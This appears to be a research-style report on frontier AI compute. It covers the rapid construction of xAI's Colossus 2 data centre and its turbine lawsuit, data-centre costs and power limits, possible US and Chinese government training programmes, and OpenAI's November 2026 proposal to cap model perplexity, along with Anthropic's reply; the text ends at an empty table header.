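A company that has secured its chips still needs a building that can power and cool them. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, was the largest known AI data centre in late 2026. xAI began work there in February 2025. By June 2026 SpaceX, which had since bought xAI, had almost a gigawatt of computing equipment running on the site. Most developers need two years or more to build at that scale.

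### How xAI built it

xAI bought a warehouse of a million square feet in March 2025, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, so it didn't have to put up a first building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* traces what followed from satellite images, cooling equipment and the chip counts in SpaceX's stock-market filing.

| Date | Stage | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Capital cost |
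|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | First 110,000 Nvidia processors | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | Another 110,000 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | At least 220,000 more | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| November 2026 | Latest estimate | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | no figure |
| February 2027 | Third building complete (projected) | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

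The November row comes from Epoch AI's database of data centres. All these figures are approximate. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a power estimate has about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Gaffney explains in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that the grid couldn't deliver enough electricity on xAI's schedule. So xAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no air permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. A year later the regulator counted 69 turbines with a total capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, roughly enough to power 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment plus cooling and other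 overheads.

The NAACP, the largest American civil rights group, sued xAI in April 2026, alleging that the company ran 27 turbines before it had the permits that federal law requires (CNA, *NAACP sues Musk's xAI, alleging illegal operation of gas turbines*). Mississippi had approved permits by the time of the suit, after a single public hearing. In June the Justice Department took xAI's side, arguing that cutting off the site's power would threaten national security. On 19 October the court refused to end the case. The Justice Department also wants the court to declare that the department can end the lawsuit itself (Moltzen 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

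On 30 October the judge ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The case can proceed, but the judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that the court had not ruled on the NAACP's request for an injunction either.

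An injunction would matter far more to xAI than a fine because it could shut down much of the site. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or $8.6 million a day if the court counted each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation. Cleanview, an energy-data firm, estimates that AI data centres can bring in $10–12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the 946 megawatts running in June would earn $26–31 million a day. SpaceX warned investors of the risk of an injunction in its filing, which also included plans to spend $2.8 billion on more turbines over three years, as The Decoder reported.

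### Abilene and Hyperion

Epoch AI estimates construction time from the first visible land clearing to the earliest evidence that a site's total power, including cooling, has reached a gigawatt. Large American sites take about 2.1 years on average. The method is imprecise because clear satellite images are infrequent and companies define "operational" differently.

| Site | Land clearing | First computing | About a gigawatt in total | Time taken |
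|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| OpenAI's Abilene site, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 29 months |
| Meta's Hyperion, Louisiana | December 2024 | January 2028 (expected) | January 2028 (expected) | about 36 months |

Abilene's eight buildings opened one or two at a time, and the early ones each took about 16 months to two years from land clearing to opening. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the finished site's computing capacity at 1.02 million H100-equivalents and its cost at $31.2 billion. The site draws power from the grid and from its own gas turbines. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had planned to expand it to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft has taken an adjacent 900-megawatt site.

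Meta's Hyperion will be much larger. Epoch AI expects it to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, while Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 4.1 million. Meta chose to have the utility Entergy build gas plants and grid connections for the site, which takes longer than using trailer-mounted turbines but should provide power for decades. New substations should be ready a year before the computers start running.

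Meta later raised its plan to 5 gigawatts and more than $50 billion. That sum can't include most of the chips, because a 5-gigawatt data centre would cost about $190 billion at typical prices. KPEL's *Meta's Richland Parish Data Center Is Now a $50 Billion Project* reports that the expansion needs ten gas plants in all and 240 miles of transmission lines, and that Meta expects to have the whole site running by 2036. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Entergy still needed approval for seven of the plants, and that one of the others had gone over budget.

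### Where the money goes

According to Epoch AI, a typical gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, including a yearly share of the $38 billion up-front price. Servers account for 60% of that annual cost.

| Part of the cost | Per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Network, building and substations | about $2.5 billion | 29% |
| Electricity | about $0.6 billion | 7% |
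| Maintenance, staff, taxes, land and water | about $0.3 billion | 4% |

The electricity figure follows from Epoch AI's assumptions. The equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, cooling and other overheads add 14%, and power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

> 1 million kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year

Epoch AI counts 24% of the purchase price of servers as a yearly cost, compared with 13% for buildings. A yearly server cost of $5.1 billion therefore implies about $21 billion of servers. The other $17 billion pays for the network, the building and its electrical connections.

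Power equipment is a fairly small part of the up-front cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites a breakdown by the research firm Bernstein, in which generators and turbines account for about 6% and transformers about 5%. On a $38 billion site, that is roughly $2.3 billion and $1.9 billion.

xAI may have spent even less on everything except the chips. A draft of SpaceX's filing put the first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry's usual figure, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. SpaceX removed the number from later versions. With chips included, Epoch AI's estimate for the site is about $38 million per megawatt, the same as for a typical one.

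### What Colossus 2 could train

A run that used all of Colossus 2 for 100 days, with the chips averaging 40% of their peak speed, would perform

> 1.5 million × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is ten times the compute of Grok 4, or eight times if the chips average only 30%.

The spending would rise less than the compute. At $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year, 100 days on 1,246 megawatts would cost about $2.9 billion, six times the estimate for Grok 4. A $5 billion run, ten times that estimate, would occupy the site for a little under six months, so the next tenfold rise in spending on a single run requires no new construction.

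To use a whole site for one training run, a company has to clear out the other users. SpaceX shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and with Cursor, the coding tool it bought. To use every chip for itself, SpaceX would have to break or buy back part of Anthropic's contract. A site's size shows how large a run could be, but owners have so far preferred to divide their sites among many jobs.

Larger sites are coming, but the record for computing capacity at one site may grow more slowly than before. Epoch AI found that it had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued, the record would rise from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 6.5 million by January 2028. The largest site Epoch AI expects by then is Hyperion, with about 4 million. But Colossus 2 went from land clearing to more than a million in 16 months, so a site that nobody has noticed yet could still overtake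 Hyperion.

Hyperion could do about 3.5–3.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months at 40% of peak speed, which is at least 70 times Grok 4's compute. The run would cost about $10 billion, only 21 times as much as Grok 4. Compute rises more than cost mostly because the chips are better. One site could come close to 100 times Grok 4's compute by late 2028, but a run costing 100 times as much as Grok 4 would still be far too large for it.

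### Joining several sites

A $50 billion run would need eight or nine gigawatts of computing equipment for nine months. The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list of planned capacity add up to 9.1 gigawatts.

| Site | Planned power for computing | Year | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,925 MW | 2028 | Anthropic |
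| Oracle, New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 | OpenAI |
| Meta's Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 | Meta |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 | SpaceX, Anthropic |

No developer will control all five. OpenAI has the best chance of assembling enough power, because it also uses Abilene and a Microsoft site in Atlanta, and is due to get about two gigawatts in Shackelford County, Texas, by the end of 2028. Together with Wisconsin and New Mexico, these sites would give it roughly seven gigawatts if Microsoft gave up its share. A $50 billion run would use all of that power, so OpenAI would have to serve its customers from whatever other capacity it could rent.

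Distance between data centres is a smaller obstacle, as Epoch AI's 2024 study found and OpenAI showed by training GPT-4.5 across several clusters. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) consider Google the best at training across data centres. Google's sites also suit this kind of training because some are close together. In mid-2026 it had four around Omaha and Lincoln, Nebraska, with a total of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, about half as many as Abilene has now.

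Differences between chips could cause more trouble. Anthropic uses Amazon's chips at New Carlisle, Google's TPUs elsewhere and Nvidia's at Colossus 2. Engineers would have to make the same computation run at matching speeds and produce nearly the same results on all three, or assign each kind of chip a separate part of the work. The second option suits reinforcement learning, where generating attempts is already separate from updating the weights.

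### What sets the pace

Colossus 2 shows that money can shorten the wait for electricity, but it also used up some of the easiest options. Small turbines on trailers are available sooner than the large, efficient ones that a permanent power plant uses. The wait for some large turbines is more than five years, according to a report from Oak Ridge, an American national laboratory. A developer that relies on the grid needs new substations, including transformers, and often new transmission lines. At Abilene, the main substation looked nearly complete in January 2026 but not fully complete until July. By then, six of the eight buildings had been roofed for months or were already running.

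Power, cooling and chip deliveries all held back Colossus 2. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that xAI had secured the resources for more than a gigawatt, but the site ran on 239 megawatts until the spring. Over the same months, cooling equipment went in one array at a time, and the chips also had to be delivered.

Large sites also need thousands of workers. Biz New Orleans' *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Campus to $50B* reports a peak of 7,500 construction jobs at Hyperion, in a parish of about 20,000 people. Meta has promised $1 billion for roads and water systems there, partly because of the strain the newcomers cause. A company can bring in workers from other states, but several sites of this size compete for the same electricians.

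The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between American states, has tried to speed up grid connections. On 18 June 2026, it ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to show that their rules let large users connect efficiently and reliably, or to propose new rules. The orders cover new sites that draw 50 megawatts or more from high-voltage lines, according to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection*. The operators had 30 days to report on whether they would have enough generation and 60 days to respond to the rest of the orders. FERC also wanted large users to pay for the grid upgrades they require, so that households don't.

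A companion order covered data centres beside power plants on the grid run by PJM, which serves parts of 13 eastern and midwestern states. According to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026), PJM must offer new kinds of service to customers that agree to limit how much power they take from the grid. This could let a data centre connect before the grid can supply all the power the centre needs.

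The orders went less far than the Trump administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). David LaCerte, a FERC commissioner, said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). By October FERC had rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off large users that lacked matching new generation, saying the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

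New rules may help sites that open late in the decade, but they won't get turbines delivered any sooner. They also don't apply to the two largest operating sites by computing power, because Memphis has no regional grid operator and most of Texas is on a grid outside FERC's authority.

### Local refusals

Local opposition blocked or delayed $130 billion of American data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $156 billion in all of 2025, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. The article also reports that 59% of Americans oppose having a data centre in their community. People object to noise, pollution, water use and higher electricity bills. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

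New York announced the first statewide moratorium on new very large data centres. In Texas, which has more of the large sites Epoch AI tracks than any other state, Governor Greg Abbott announced a pause on about 1,800 projects until the state had audited their effects on water, communities and the grid. Work already well advanced seems to have continued, since Oracle had delivered two more buildings at Abilene by 10 September. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) notes that some governments now restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one.

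A blocked project often moves elsewhere, and developers have begun to sue. Hill County, Texas, withdrew its one-year ban after a developer took it to court. The $130 billion figure also includes delayed projects as well as cancelled ones, so it overstates the capacity lost for good. Even so, a year spent finding another county is about half the time it takes to build a gigawatt data centre.

### Whether power is the binding limit

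There is a strong case that power will limit training runs before money does. Data centres already use 4–5% of American electricity, and the Electric Power Research Institute projects 9–17% by 2030. Few other countries could accommodate the growth instead. Thirty gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Supplying a single huge site is harder still, because all the power has to reach one place.

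Power makes up little of the cost of a gigawatt data centre. If electricity doubled in price, the site would cost 7% more a year. If turbines, generators and transformers all doubled in price, it would cost $4.2 billion, or 11%, more to build. That is four or five months of revenue at Cleanview's estimate of $10–12 million per megawatt a year, and OpenAI's forecasts for 2026 suggest a similar figure of about $10 million. A developer that can open a year earlier by overpaying for power equipment should therefore do so, as xAI did.

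The evidence so far suggests that paying more can get power to one site sooner, but that this would not work for many sites at once. xAI paid for turbines instead of waiting for the grid. If every developer tried to do the same, they would bid for the same turbines, and manufacturers need years to make more. Higher spending would then affect who gets power first but do little to increase the total supply.

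Time is the harder limit during a short crossing. If a developer breaks ground the day the crossing begins, takes 2.1 years to build and trains for nine months, the run finishes almost three years later, about when the median crossing in Davidson's simulations ends. At xAI's pace, it would finish in a little over two years. Most of the largest runs in a three-year crossing would therefore have to use sites that developers had started, or at least found land and power for, before the crossing began.

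## A government crash programme on the scale of Apollo

A government can pay for a training run that no company would expect to profit from. In an emergency, it can also make companies give up chips, turbines or their places in a queue. Advocates of a government AI programme usually compare it to the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

### What officials hope to gain

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence its top recommendation. The commission defined this as systems at least as good as people at every kind of thinking, according to MeriTalk. It wanted Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts, according to the online discussion *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style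 AI initiative*. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest priority rating, so that suppliers would fill those orders first. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

American officials have since made similar arguments. In October 2026 President Trump wrote that many people consider superintelligence bigger than the Industrial Revolution, in a post quoted in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026). A Pentagon official said that government-owned AI computing would "build the strategic advantage we need", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* reports that the Pentagon and the agency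 responsible for nuclear weapons will use AI to design, test and certify weapons components faster.

China's 2017 national plan called AI a strategic technology and set the goal of leading the world in it by 2030. A 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that the whole nation should work to master advanced chips and basic software.

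These motives could support much more spending than profit does, because the aim is to be ahead. If a rival trains a larger model, that can seem reason enough to match it. But designing weapons or analysing intelligence mostly requires reliable AI on secure computers, and a government could buy that without paying for the largest training run in the world.

### What Washington has directed and spent

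In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order and a national-security memorandum telling agencies to adopt AI faster. Later that month the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, mostly for defence. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that the request set nothing aside for the AI software the two directives required. Lackey's company sells such software, so it has an interest in seeing it funded.

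The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) contained the Pentagon's largest AI request, $46.0 billion for government-owned computing, ranging from regional centres with a "strategic training core" to portable units for use in the field. The five large cloud companies together spend that much in three weeks. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the typical price of a commercial site, the request would buy about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the capacity of Colossus 2.

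Congress may not provide even that, because the AI request has no clear route to approval. The $46 billion was part of a $350 billion package that the White House hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary defence bill in November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists munitions, missile defence, drones and fighter aircraft among the items funded. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that in early December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said reconciliation was no longer the plan for the coming year and the administration was considering "different vehicles".

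The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, has more money. Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion and companies $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The federal money also pays for research grants and data. Science adviser Michael Kratsios placed the mission in a tradition of "national mobilizations" in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). But $5 billion is about 0.6% of what the five cloud companies are investing in 2026. Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft instead offers about $468 million for Genesis work.

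Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that a lack of funding limits it. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that he had warned earlier in the year about China's pace and a gap in the government's own AI supercomputing.

The White House has preferred to coordinate the companies. In September it announced an accord with them, and the vice president praised cooperation over regulation, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of four senior officials, to coordinate federal work on AI. His announcement gave it no budget or power to direct how the companies use their chips.

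### From dollars to a training run

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated what a much larger programme could achieve if the American government pooled private companies' computing resources and spent the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They assumed that money and political support would be available, leaving only physical limits.

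The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American output at its peak, which was about $122 billion a year when Berg and Ho wrote. NASA took 0.8% at the peak of Apollo, or $244 billion. Their first calculation spends the larger sum every year for three years. It assumes that 80% of the money goes on hardware, that each dollar initially buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, and that this improves by 30% a year:

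> 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second

That is the peak speed of about 17 million H100s. The project then uses all of them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Berg and Ho assume that the chips average 40% of their peak and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the usual 16-bit kind but twice as fast:

> 1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

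Their second calculation starts from Nvidia's sales. They estimated that the AI hardware already in the United States was worth $99 billion, and that companies would add about $230 billion a year on existing trends. By the end of 2027, the total would be about 27 million H100-equivalents. They estimated that a 100-day run on those chips would perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and used 2 × 10²⁹ as their headline figure.

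Two of these numbers need correcting. Berg and Ho describe 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP as about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, but it is about 5,700 times. The 10,000 multiple fits their headline figure instead. Under the assumptions of the first calculation, 27 million H100-equivalents would perform only about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and they would have to average 65% of their peak speed to reach 3 × 10²⁹. The corrected range of 1.2 to 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP is still 240 to 360 times Grok 4's compute.

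The run would cost far less than the programme. Three years at $244 billion a year comes to $732 billion. If the equipment lasts four years, as Berg and Ho assume elsewhere, 100 days of use accounts for about $50 billion. That is a hundred times the estimated cost of Grok 4's run, and less than 5% of annual defence spending. So an Apollo-sized programme that devoted all its chips to one run would raise spending on a run a hundredfold, which companies can't yet afford to do.

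### The electricity estimate

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, and they considered the hardest case, with all of them at one site. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could put the project's orders first under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industrial production for national defence. Berg and Ho also suggested taking power from existing plants near large sites in Texas or Pennsylvania. They estimated that the extra power would take only about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's.

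The 7.4-gigawatt estimate looks too low. It assumes 40% utilisation, which is reasonable for estimating how much computation the chips do but not how much electricity they use, because chips still draw a lot of power while they wait for data. In Epoch AI's later cost model, equipment runs at 71% of its rated power, which would raise the estimate to about 13 gigawatts. Chips as efficient as those planned for Meta's Hyperion site would need about 12 gigawatts, and chips like those at Colossus 2 would need 23. Even 12 gigawatts is more than the five largest planned American sites will have in total.

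That makes a single giant site unrealistic by the end of 2027, whatever priority the government gives it. But the project could leave most chips where they are, in buildings that already have power, and link the sites. OpenAI linked sites on a much smaller scale to train GPT-4.5.

### Why more money would now do less

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the $1,073 billion bill at 3.22% of output, which implies a US economy of about $33 trillion. At the same shares of output as the originals, the Manhattan Project would now cost $133 billion a year and Apollo $267 billion.

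The five cloud companies are investing about $795 billion in 2026, or 2.4% of US GDP, which is three times Apollo's peak share. Even Juniewicz's narrower figure, which counts only AI infrastructure built inside the United States, is about 0.8%, roughly equal to Apollo's peak.

An extra $267 billion from the government in 2027 would raise total spending about a quarter above the $1,090 billion that Wachter and Wachter expect from the companies. Chip factories can't expand that quickly, so the government would get about a fifth of the new equipment by outbidding the companies, which would get that much less. The money could also finance more chip factories, but most of those would open after 2028.

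Taking a share of the chips already running would be much faster. At the end of 2025 the five leading American laboratories together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. Berg and Ho expected pooling to give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which would bring larger runs forward by about a year even without new power.

If the United States still has three-quarters of the world's AI compute, it will have about 30 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, more than Berg and Ho expected for the end of 2027. The next table shows what the government could do by using part of that total for 100 days, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 30% of peak speed and a cost scaled from that of Colossus 2.

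| Share of American AI chips | H100-equivalents | Compute, compared with Grok 4 | Cost of the run | Cost, compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 million | 16× | $6 billion | 12× |
| 25% | 7.5 million | 39× | $15 billion | 30× |
| 50% | 15 million | 78× | $29 billion | 60× |
| 100% | 30 million | 156× | $59 billion | 120× |

A $50 billion run would need about 85% of the chips for 100 days, or about 30% of them for nine months. No company has that many, but a government might assemble them without buying any new ones.

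The government would have to take the chips from companies that are already using them, though. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of about $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute, half of America's AI chips would support about $50 billion of sales in 100 days. The government would probably have to compensate the companies for lost business as well as pay for the chips, and the companies' customers might still go elsewhere. Nobody has used the Defense Production Act to take over an industry's working data centres on this scale, and some owners would go to court.

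A government also controls permits. Washington could offer federal land, shorten its own reviews and support developers in lawsuits, as it has already done for xAI. Local governments could still refuse projects. Because a site takes about two years to build, faster permits would help mainly from 2029.

### Preparation and war

Berg and Ho doubted that a project could move as fast as their calculation suggests, partly because trial runs take time. A run 240 to 360 times the size of Grok 4's is about two and a half tenfold steps away. If each step took two years to prepare, as GPT-4.5 did, the project would need about five years. It might go faster by combining the laboratories' staff and testing several designs at once, much as the Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material. But later trial runs would still depend on the results of earlier ones.

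The money would also arrive more slowly than in their calculation, which begins at Apollo's peak share. President Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, and NASA's budget didn't peak until 1966. An AI programme that grew at that pace would still be expanding when a three-year crossing period ended. Pooling doesn't require waiting for the budget to grow, which is another reason to expect a hurried government to try it first.

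A war over Taiwan would make a crash programme more likely but would also cut off most of its new chips. Berg and Ho mention both effects without saying which would be larger. Existing chips might be enough for a first big run, since a run with a hundred times Grok 4's compute would need about two-thirds of those in the United States for 100 days. The armed forces would also want chips, and the country could not replace those that wore out. Such a war would therefore allow one very large run but make a larger one afterwards difficult.

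### China has less to spend and less to buy

China's biggest technology companies invest much less than their American rivals. The table combines figures from City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*, converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | $40.5 billion | $7.5 billion | −$5.1 billion |
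| Tencent | $30.9 billion | $12.1 billion | −$10.3 billion |

Their capital spending was just under $20 billion, less than a tenth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent. Tencent's figure was unusually high, more than its total for all of 2025. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned to spend 160 billion yuan (about $24 billion) in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *China’s Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals*. If Alibaba and Tencent kept up their third-quarter pace for a year, the three companies would spend about $100 billion, an eighth of the American total.

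Alibaba's AI customers don't yet bring in enough to pay for much more spending. Its AI products brought in $2.7 billion in the quarter, according to Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026), about a sixth of Anthropic's revenue. That revenue has more than doubled year on year for 13 straight quarters, so the gap could narrow. Alibaba sold $10 billion of shares in August to pay for computing and plans to have more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. At the typical American price, 20 gigawatts would cost $760 billion, or 25 years of Alibaba's spending at the third-quarter rate. Building in China is probably cheaper and some of the capacity already exists, but Alibaba would still have to spend far more than it does now.

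The Chinese state could supply some of the money. In 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $51 billion at the same exchange rate. In 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of support for the AI industry over five years. Much of this will go to chipmakers and other suppliers, so it can't simply be added to what the technology companies spend on data centres.

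American export controls limit what this money can buy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it later restricted high-bandwidth memory too. The Netherlands doesn't let ASML sell its EUV machines there, so Chinese factories have to make chips with older equipment, which raises costs and limits output. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds, but he continued to bar sales of Blackwell chips there.

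A Chinese company that could buy only the generation of chips before Blackwell would pay about twice as much as an American one for the same compute, even with a licence. If the three Chinese companies paid double on all their purchases, the $100 billion a year they spend would buy what $50 billion buys in the United States. Chinese companies can avoid part of this cost by renting newer chips in other countries, but the US government could still cut off their access. The Chinese government has also added to the shortage by discouraging purchases of some Nvidia chips, to create demand for Chinese ones.

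By pooling its chips, China could still exceed the largest known American training run. In May 2025 it had about 15% of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters. If it kept that share, which is doubtful under the export controls, it would have about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. A run ten times the size of Grok 4's would need a third of them for 100 days. Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, and China adds generating capacity much faster. But its engineers would have to combine several kinds of Nvidia and Chinese chips at many sites.

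If China spent the same share of its output on AI as the United States spent on Apollo at its peak, that would be about $165 billion a year, more than the three companies spend now. The same share of US output is a third of what the five cloud companies are investing in 2026. China's government could therefore increase its country's AI spending proportionally much more than Washington could. But until Chinese factories can make more advanced chips, a lot of the extra money would go into higher prices.

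## The November 2026 proposal for agreed limits on frontier models

Developers could also stop short of what their money, chips and power allow. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the leading laboratories agree to do so. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want limits even for AI that shares human goals perfectly, because people may not be able to control something far beyond their understanding.

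The first safeguard they want is monitorability, meaning that people can still tell what a model is doing and why. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the technical case eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. His example of a suitable milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He didn't specify a first limit or a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the plan doesn't settle who would check compliance. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" in a post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

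### Perplexity as a yardstick

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Perplexity measures how good those predictions are on text the model hasn't trained on. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called pre-training loss:

> log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

If a model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code.

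| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began solving open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

The last row is an obvious place for a first limit, and OpenAI may reach it soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the newer rate and almost three years at the older one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's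 shape is partly a measurement artefact, but notes that the test set is small.

### What a cap would do to pre-training

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that each tenfold increase in training compute lowered the loss by about 11%. If that still holds, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five times as much effective compute, and lowering it to 0.68 takes about nine times as much. These figures are rough because the 2020 result came from different text and much smaller models. Pachocki points out that part of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go.

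A cap on perplexity is therefore a cap on the effective compute of pre-training. At recent growth rates (3.5× a year for spending, 1.49× for chips and 3× for algorithms), a developer would use up a fivefold allowance in seven months. If spending stayed flat, better chips and algorithms would still use it up in 13 months.

Once a developer reached the cap, its pre-training would get cheaper. Better chips and algorithms together cut the cost of reaching a fixed perplexity about 4.5-fold a year, so a model that cost $500 million to pre-train would cost about $110 million a year later and $25 million the year after that. Under a cap on dollars or FLOP, developers could instead keep spending up to the limit while better algorithms continued to improve their models.

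### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家) give the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

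| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
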